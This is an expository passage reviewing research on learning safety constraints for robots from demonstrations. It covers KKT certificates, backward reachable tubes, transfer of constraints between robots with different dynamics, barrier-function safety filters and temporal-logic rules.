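In their 2020 analysis, Chou and colleagues compare what a learner can certify from locally and globally optimal demonstrations. Both kinds of trajectory satisfy the KKT conditions, but for a globally optimal one, no safe trajectory may have a lower objective value. This extra requirement excludes some candidate constraints, and a state is certified unsafe when all the remaining candidates classify it as unsafe. Any state that can be certified unsafe from locally optimal demonstrations can therefore also be certified unsafe from globally optimal ones, if the learner starts with the same candidates.

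The learner can sometimes certify a much larger area as unsafe if the demonstrations are globally optimal rather than only locally optimal. In one example, two demonstrations pass an obstacle that the learner knows to be a box. If they are globally optimal, the existence of better trajectories certifies a substantial area as unsafe. If they are only locally optimal, the learner certifies no area, since an infinitely thin horizontal line could stop both paths from improving. In another example, the learner certifies the whole obstacle in both cases. Two thin lines could explain the demonstrations, but a single box that contains both lines must also contain the space between them.

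Assuming global optimality helps only if the demonstrations are globally optimal, and a person who walks round the longer side of a pillar gives one that isn't. The KKT method doesn't need this assumption. It can also handle an unknown cost function by certifying only what holds for every cost function the learner considers possible, though this again means fewer certificates.

If an expert's path costs up to 10% more than the optimal one, the argument from lower-cost routes still works with a stricter cut-off. The KKT certificates can't be corrected this way, because a known excess in cost does not generally determine how badly a trajectory violates the KKT conditions. Chou and colleagues report that KKT certificates from imperfect demonstrations still tend to be correct, but they can't guarantee it.

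### A slope limit from one drive

Most certificates so far have been about positions, but those in the terrain experiment by Chou and colleagues were about slopes. The program recovered the slope limit of 0.05 exactly from a single simulated drive.

From the drive, the learner can certify as safe every place that is as steep as some place on the route, whereas a constraint on position would let it certify only the ground under the robot's wheels. It can also certify slopes as unsafe: if a shortcut crosses only slopes found on the route and one interval of steeper slopes, that interval is unsafe on every hill. The slope limit also applies to tasks with other starts and goals, although the learner has seen only one task.

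A single trajectory can therefore yield a global constraint if the learner has the right constraint space. Pooling tasks can provide evidence that applies elsewhere, and so can choosing a feature that means the same thing everywhere. But the researchers supplied the information that slope was the right feature, and the drive didn't show it. If the robot actually slips on wet grass, and the steep parts of this hill happen to be wet, the learner will mistake slope for the cause and apply that error to every hill.

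The shell theorem applies to slopes too. On smooth ground, a robot can't get from a slope of 0.04 to one of 0.10 without crossing all the slopes in between. A shortcut over very steep ground therefore usually contains several uncertain intervals, and the drive alone may certify only the lowest of them as unsafe. Recovering the complete limit probably required something more, such as the program's bias toward smooth sets. In practice, one could reasonably assume that steeper ground is never safer, so if one interval is certified as unsafe, all the steeper ones are unsafe too.

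### Four kinds of guarantee

Of the four groups, only Chou and colleagues certify individual states. Lindner and colleagues certify whole policies inside the convex hull, while Kim and colleagues' theorem limits the average over future tasks. Methods such as Li and Berenson's or Calinon and colleagues' give no guarantee beyond the demonstrated path.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
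|---|---|---|---|
| Per state | any route, in any task, through certified safe states | optimal experts, known cost and dynamics, right constraint space and shape | too few certified states to reach the goal |
| Per policy | the expected costs of one way of behaving | experts who are safe on average, right features | occasional violations, if the limits allow them |
| On average over tasks | the expected cost across many future tasks | similar future tasks, true constraint among the candidates | serious violations in a particular task |
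| None beyond the path | the recorded movement | an unchanged environment | anything off the path |

Per-state certificates are the easiest to reuse, because a planner can assemble certified states into routes that nobody has demonstrated. Certified policies can be mixed, but a planner can't cut them up and recombine the pieces. If safety is certified only on average over tasks, the owner can't tell whether the robot's next task is one of the unsafe ones.

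But per-state certificates can't replace the others, because some constraints don't forbid any state. In the coin-toss example, there is no unsafe action to certify, but it is easy to recognise a policy that respects the limits.

A per-state certificate also covers only the plan, not how well the robot follows it. Zhang and colleagues gave a planner the true obstacles in their four mazes. In one maze, the robot still spent 6% of its time steps in forbidden space because its controller cut across corners. With the constraints their own method learned, the figure was 4% to 9%, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. These violation rates are evidence of how a method performs in these mazes, but they don't show which states are safe in a new one.

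### Planning through uncertified space

A plan that stays inside the certified safe set is guaranteed to be safe. If no such plan is possible, Chou and colleagues suggest avoiding only the certified unsafe states. They call the resulting plan "not definitely unsafe", which is a much weaker guarantee because the plan may pass through any amount of uncertain space.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that the cautious approach fails in most realistic settings. In a cluttered home, a few demonstrations will touch only a few of the many constraints, so the certified safe set may be tiny or disconnected. Their method therefore lets the robot enter uncertain space, but takes into account how likely each plan is to be safe.

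The program first finds every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. If the unsafe set is a union of boxes, it searches for the largest block of parameter values that all satisfy the KKT conditions, sets that block aside, and repeats until no such block is left. This search always finishes and misses no consistent constraint. The program then takes a prior, which gives each constraint a probability before any demonstrations, and removes the constraints that don't fit the demonstrations.

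With a uniform prior, the probability that a plan is safe is the share of consistent constraints that it satisfies. Suppose an obstacle is between 1 and 3 metres high and every height is equally likely. A flight at 2.5 metres is then safe with probability 0.75. The planner can look for the safest plan or trade safety against cost by minimising

$$\frac{\text{cost of the plan}}{\text{probability that it is safe}}.$$

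If flying at 3 metres costs 10, flying at 2.8 metres costs 8.8 and flying at 2.5 metres costs 8, the ratios are 10, 9.8 and 10.7. The planner chooses 2.8 metres, which has the lowest ratio and a 10% risk.

As the robot moves, the program removes the constraints that new sensor evidence contradicts and plans again if necessary. It can also prepare alternative plans for the points where the robot might meet an obstacle.

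Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. One demonstration certified that the squared size of the control input could safely reach 97.85, but left values between 97.85 and 100 uncertain. No plan could satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstration within the time allowed. The planner produced a route that passed over every possible position of the obstacle but risked exceeding the control limit. This planner averaged 0.54 constraint violations per run. A planner that sampled possible constraints and satisfied as many as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only states certified as unsafe averaged 9.10.

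In another test, the quadrotor had to cross a maze with five obstacles whose sizes were mostly unknown. It could see two metres ahead and never entered a state from which a collision was inevitable. Here a guaranteed safe route existed, but its cost was 6.29, while the new planner averaged 1.28. A planner that explored optimistically averaged 5.51 because it often tried a likely dead end.

These results show that it helps to distinguish between likely and unlikely constraints. But in both comparisons, the true constraints came from a uniform draw over the consistent set, as the planner assumed. The tests therefore don't show how well the planner would perform with a poor prior or with demonstrations that violate the optimality assumption.

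A third test comes closer to this. A seven-jointed arm had to move round a shelf, using information from two demonstrations, and it hit a box that neither demonstration had revealed. It could sense only that some point on its hand had touched something. No single box could explain both this contact and the demonstrations, so the program added a second one and found a way round. The joints moved 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and the assumption of boxes, and 143.31 with an optimistic planner. Acting can thus reveal that the assumed shape is too simple, even where safe demonstrations can't. However, this required a collision, which is acceptable when the obstacle is a shelf but not when it is a person.

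The robot's owner can also ask for more demonstrations before letting it act. Subramanian and colleagues proposed confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning in 2024 to check whether the available demonstrations are enough to trust the learned constraint. Zhang and colleagues count it among the methods that try to reduce the risk of violations but still need data from interaction with the environment. However, more demonstrations can't supply the missing evidence for the last two cells of the 5×5 grid.

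## Whether a learned constraint holds for new tasks and new dynamics

Assuming that a constraint is global lets a robot learn it once and reuse it in every later task. This fails if the tasks don't share the constraint, as with the full glass. Even when they do, the learned constraint may depend partly on which robot was recorded.

### The tree and the stopping distance

Qadri and colleagues give the example of a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set $\mathcal F$ contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states and all the states from which the car can no longer avoid hitting one. A safe driver stays out of the entire tube.

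Suppose the track is too narrow for steering, so the driver can only brake. A car with speed $v$ and braking power $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If $d$ is its distance from the tree, the tube contains all the states with

$$d<\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40. If both are 25 metres from the tree, the slow car can still stop, but the fast one is certain to crash. Position alone can't describe the tube, because a careful driver may also pass the 25-metre mark at a lower speed. Once the state includes speed, the same formula covers both cars only if they have the same brakes. If the fast car could brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 80 metres to stop.

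The general definition also allows for disturbances such as wind. A state belongs to the tube if no way of driving can avoid failure under the worst possible disturbance. Engineers compute the tube with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a value $V(s)$. This value is the closest the car will come to the tree with the best possible driving and the worst possible wind, and it is negative if the car hits the tree. In the example without wind, $V=d-v^2/2b$, which is 15 for the slow car and −15 for the fast one.

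### Why safe demonstrations can't separate the two sets

Lemma 4.1 of Qadri and colleagues compares two problems an expert might be solving:

$$\max_\pi P(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,\mathbb 1[\,\cdot\in\mathcal F])=0,\qquad \max_\pi P(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,\mathbb 1[\,\cdot\in\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)])=0.$$

Here $P$ is any measure of performance, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$ is the tube, and $J$ measures the expected time spent in the forbidden set. According to the lemma, both problems have the same solutions. A driver who never hits the tree can't have entered the tube, because a crash would have followed. The tube also includes the crash itself, so staying out of it means never hitting the tree. The two constraints therefore permit the same behaviour, and recordings of safe, optimal driving can't show which one the driver had in mind.

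The proof assumes that a crash is certain once the car enters the tube. With wind, a crash is certain only in the worst case, so a driver who expects a mild breeze might pass through the tube unharmed. The recordings must also be long enough for any crash to happen before they end. If a recording ends with the car at full speed five metres from the tree, the car is already in the tube but hasn't crashed yet.

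Theorem 4.2 shows that a certain idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game picks the tube. It has three steps:

1. With no constraint yet, the program trains an agent to maximise its reward plus its entropy, a bonus for random behaviour. Because of this bonus, the agent visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert maximises the same sum but obeys the true constraint. It never enters the tube, and the bonus makes it visit every state outside.
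3. The program trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's.

If $\rho_{\text{agent}}$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}$ measure how often each visits a state, the best classifier is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

A state where the agent spends 2% of its time and the expert 1% gets a value of $\log2\approx0.69$. The value is infinite for any state that the agent visits and the expert never does. These states are exactly the tube, and one round is enough to find them.

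The theorem assumes one task, an entropy bonus for both the expert and the agent, and exact solutions to both training problems. Real experts don't visit every safe state, but Qadri and colleagues point out that recordings of many tasks can provide that coverage if the tasks share their states, dynamics and constraint.

The proof also seems to require that every state outside the tube be reachable without entering it. Suppose a wall surrounds an empty courtyard. The unconstrained agent drives through the wall and visits the courtyard, but the expert never gets there. The classifier then marks the courtyard as unsafe, although a car inside it could avoid the wall.

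### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to go around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Each car drifts forward at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5, so it can reverse at 0.9, while the sluggish one can change its speed by only 0.7 and reverse at 0.1. The cars also differ in how fast they can turn.

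The researchers computed each car's true tube on a grid of eight million states and compared it with the constraint the multi-task game learned from demonstrations. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and its learned constraint resembled that tube. The evidence is mostly visual. The researchers also report accuracy scores averaged over three training runs, but they label these as comparisons with the failure set, not the tube.

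The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this is why people have assumed that these methods recover the failure set, since earlier studies often used agile systems. The robot on the three-by-three grid is also agile in this sense, because it can always step somewhere other than the centre.

If the dynamics stay the same, an agent that knows the tube doesn't have to discover by trial and error that it must brake 40 metres before the tree. It has fewer policies to search through, so Qadri and colleagues expect it to need fewer samples. They compare the tube to a value function in reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to find a good policy but is harder to reuse than a reward function. The method can also estimate a tube when nobody can specify the failure set, which the usual solvers need as input.

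The result is therefore no objection to reusing a constraint for new goals with the same robot. All those tasks have the same tube.

### Giving the constraint to another robot

For new dynamics, Qadri and colleagues consider three cases, in which the more agile a robot is, the smaller its tube:

- If the demonstrations come from a fully agile robot, the learned constraint is the failure set. A less agile robot can use it without becoming too cautious.
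- If they come from a less agile robot than the one that will use the constraint, the new robot will avoid states it could have escaped from. A car with brakes of 10 m/s² could stop from 20 m/s in 20 metres, but it would have to respect the 40 metres of the car in the recordings.
- If they come from a moderately agile robot and a sluggish one uses the constraint, they conclude that the sluggish robot will also be too cautious.

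The third conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Any policy that keeps the sluggish car from hitting the tree also keeps it out of the sluggish car's tube. The moderate car's tube lies inside that one, so the constraint learned from the moderate car forbids nothing the sluggish car could safely do. For example, a car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² must be at least 20 metres from the tree when it is approaching at 10 m/s, while the constraint learned from a car that brakes at 5 m/s² requires only 10 metres. By this argument, a constraint can transfer to any less agile robot without ruling out safe behaviour, and is too restrictive only for more agile robots.

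In all three cases, the new robot is safe if it avoids the borrowed set along its whole route, because every tube contains the failure set. But a controller that checks only the next moment isn't enough to keep it safe. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the tree, the sluggish car is outside the borrowed set, so the controller lets it continue, although it already can't stop in time. The new robot must also be no bigger than the old one, since a wider car hits the tree from positions where a narrow one would pass. If an agile robot starts inside the borrowed tube, no permitted policy exists, a problem Qadri and colleagues also mention.

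They suggest two untested remedies. One is to learn a constraint for each of several robots and keep only the states that every constraint forbids, which should come close to the failure set. But if the tubes are nested, this just gives the smallest tube, and recording only the most agile robot would have been enough. The idea is more useful if one robot brakes better and another turns better.

The other remedy is to state the constraint in features that don't depend on the dynamics and that the new robot can match. Lindner and colleagues' constraints on collisions and tailgating use such features, and their agent stayed safe when the other drivers became aggressive.

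### Misled or merely undecided

Qadri and colleagues explain what happens when a method has to choose one constraint. They don't discuss methods that keep every consistent constraint, but the lemma suggests that these methods would leave some states unclassified rather than misclassify them. If the failure set and the tube are both candidates, both fit the recordings. A state just before the tree is then safe under one candidate and unsafe under the other, so the learner can't certify it as safe or unsafe.

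The argument from shortcuts leads to the same conclusion. A shortcut that obeys the car's dynamics and passes through the tube must go on to hit the tree. The integer program of Chou and colleagues requires at least one state on that shortcut to be unsafe, and a state inside the tree meets this requirement. The shortcut is therefore not enough for the program to certify the approach to the tree as unsafe.

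This protection ends when the user asks for a single answer, for example by adding a preference for smooth sets, because the preference may favour either candidate. The choice of constraint space can also decide between the candidates. In the braking example, a learner that describes constraints by position alone can't represent the tube, and it certifies the 25-metre mark as safe as soon as one driver rolls slowly past it.

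In their 2018 abstract, Chou and colleagues claim that their method "generalizes across system dynamics". Their experiments support this only in the sense that the method works for different kinds of robot. They learned a separate constraint for the single integrator, the double integrator and the Dubins' car, each from that system's demonstrations. They didn't apply a constraint learned from one system to another.

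Still, their certificates should transfer better than a learned tube. If the method's assumptions hold, a state certified unsafe is in the failure set, so every robot of the same size has to avoid it. A state certified safe is harder to reuse, because the certificate shows only that being there isn't a failure. The new robot still needs a complete plan that its own brakes and steering can carry out.

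The program could probably combine recordings of different robots. The dynamics matter only when it samples lower-cost trajectories, so each robot could have its own sampler while all of them shared one set of unsafe cells. An agile robot's recordings would be especially useful, because the robot has more alternatives to the demonstrated route, which lets the program certify more cells as unsafe. None of these papers tests this.

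It would also require the correct dynamics for every robot. Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics from the demonstrations and analyze how errors in the learned model affect the recovered constraint when its general form is known.

### A learned tube as a safety filter

Recent projects have tested several kinds of reuse, though none of the three below changes a robot's dynamics while keeping everything else the same. The first, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, builds directly on the result about the tube. A control barrier function $B(x)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a simple version, a safety filter takes the control that an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible so that

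$$\frac{dB}{dt}+\alpha B\ge0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha=1$ and $B=0.5$, the function may fall by at most 0.5 per second. When $B=0$, it may not fall at all, so the robot never crosses into the unsafe states.

Such a filter can work only if the robot can remain in the safe states. A robot outside the tube can stay outside it, but a robot outside the failure set may be unable to avoid entering it, so the tube is more useful to learn for this purpose.

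The researchers start with a controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. They learn a constraint from the differences between its filtered behaviour and the expert's, use that constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural network for $B$ on the labels. For comparison, they also trained a network on the true labels:

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
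|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Dubins' car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car. They were much worse for the quadrotor, although two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations did even worse, with collisions in 66% and 75% of runs. Part of the problem was a shortcut that speeds up training by trying controls from a coarse grid. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%, which is still high for a method meant to guarantee safety.

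The tests used new start states, and for the single integrator also new goals, but kept the obstacles and dynamics from training. The results therefore show that a learned constraint can be turned into a working filter, but not whether the filter would work on another robot. It probably wouldn't without retraining, because a less agile robot may be unable to satisfy the condition on $B$ in states the network classifies as safe.

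Even changing the goal could cause problems. The single integrator's experts stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked open space farther away as unsafe. A filter based on this constraint might keep the robot from reaching a goal in that space.

### Rules about order in new surroundings

Some rules depend on what has happened before. For example, a robot may have to avoid blue areas until it has reached a green one. No fixed set of unsafe positions can express this rule, because the same blue area is first forbidden and later allowed. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

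Their method is based on Kim and colleagues' game. On the constraint side, a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters formulas. It favors short formulas that the agents' trajectories often violate, and it gives a score of zero to any formula that a demonstration violates. The policy side then trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the chosen formula. To make this possible, the program adds to the agent's state a record of progress through the formula, such as whether the agent has already reached green.

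The surroundings changed between training and testing, but the true rule didn't:

- In two navigation tasks, the coloured areas varied in number, size and position, and the workspace was 1.5 times larger.
- In a wiping task, the robot had to press on wavy surfaces with varying frequencies.
- In a task where a gripper inserts a peg, the hole was tilted by 45 or 90 degrees to either side. In the demonstrations, it was never tilted by more than 10.

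Cho and colleagues trained a new agent in each new environment, using the constraint learned earlier. Their method had the lowest violation rate in every task. The five baselines, including Kim and colleagues' game, had rates above 85.9%, except for an imitation method that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. The comparison is rather unfair to the three baselines that learn constraints, because their constraints depend only on the current state and action and so can't represent rules about order.

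With the new method, the robot still violated the true rule in 63.3% of the peg insertions. Cho and colleagues explain that they count a whole run as a violation even if the robot breaks the rule for a single moment, and that their training algorithm trades some safety for reward. To test the formulas separately, they took one learned formula per task and generated 1,000 trajectories that fully obeyed it. These trajectories broke the true rule in 1.3% and 18.5% of cases in the two navigation tasks, 0% in wiping and 11.2% in peg insertion. Most of the violations in the peg task therefore seem to come from the agent and not from the formula it was given.

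The formulas probably transferred well because of the features used to describe the states. The navigation formulas use the distance to the nearest area of each colour, and the peg formulas use positions relative to the hole. Moving an area or tilting the hole doesn't change what these features mean. For example, the learned navigation rule required a distance of at least 0.205 from red, where the true limit was 0.2. That rule can apply on any map.

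Cho and colleagues also transferred a constraint learned in simulation to a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. They don't report violation rates for these trials. Each trial needed four hours of training on the real robot, so the robot still had to learn how to follow the transferred constraint. In a more dangerous task, the robot might cause harm during that training.

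### Limits that belong to the robot

A constraint can come from the environment, such as a tree that stays in place when the car changes, or from the robot itself, such as a stiff joint that remains when the arm's task changes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the second kind in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*. Two simulated robots carry an object together, and one of them has an unknown limit, such as a joint that turns too slowly. A helper watches this robot work with another partner, then takes the partner's place in a task the helper hasn't seen before.

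The limited robot's movements alone may not reveal its limit. If it never stretches out its arm, it may be unable to, or it may not have needed to. Its partner's behaviour provides further evidence, because the partner has to compensate for whatever the robot can't do. The helper therefore predicts how both robots would act under each possible limit and compares these predictions with the recording. Suppose the partner lifts its end of the beam unusually high, which has probability 0.4 if the other robot's elbow is restricted and 0.1 if it isn't. If a restricted and an unrestricted elbow were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the elbow is restricted is now 0.8.

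The demonstrations took place without obstacles, and in the new tasks obstacles blocked the direct way. The task and the helper changed, while the limited robot and its limits stayed the same. After eight demonstrations, the helpers completed the following numbers of trials out of 27:

| Setting | Possible limits | Helper without the demonstrations | Helper with inferred limits | Helper told the true limits |
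|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents pushing a rod in the plane | 2,665 | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Two fixed robot arms | 172 | 0 | 23 | 24 |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 475 | 7 | 17 | 19 |

The helper did almost as well with inferred limits as with the true ones. In the hardest setting, even the helper with the true limits failed eight times, so most of the failures there weren't due to the inference. A helper that only imitated the earlier partner failed all 81 trials, so the demonstrated movements alone were of little use once there were obstacles. The helper without the demonstrations is a weaker comparison for the fixed arms, because it also failed every trial that had no obstacles.

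Watching both robots made the inferred limits more accurate in both settings with robot arms. After eight demonstrations, the error was 0.019 for the fixed arms, compared with 0.043 when the program used only the limited robot's behaviour. For the mobile arms, it was 0.009 compared with 0.042. (The error is the share of possible restrictions that the program gets wrong.)

Ye and colleagues made the inference easier by giving the helper the goals, the dynamics, the complete list of possible limits and the general model by which the robots choose their actions. They also used that model to generate the demonstrations, and they tested only three limits per setting. A worn motor in a real robot may not match any limit on the list, and a human partner may compensate in ways the model doesn't predict.

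The method also depends on knowing that the demonstrations contained no obstacles, much as Chou and colleagues must know the robot's limits to infer the obstacles. If a robot keeps away from one corner of a room and the learner knows neither the robot's limits nor what is in the corner, either an obstacle or the robot's limits could explain the recording. The next robot should avoid the corner if there is an obstacle in it, but can use it freely if only the first robot's limits kept it away.
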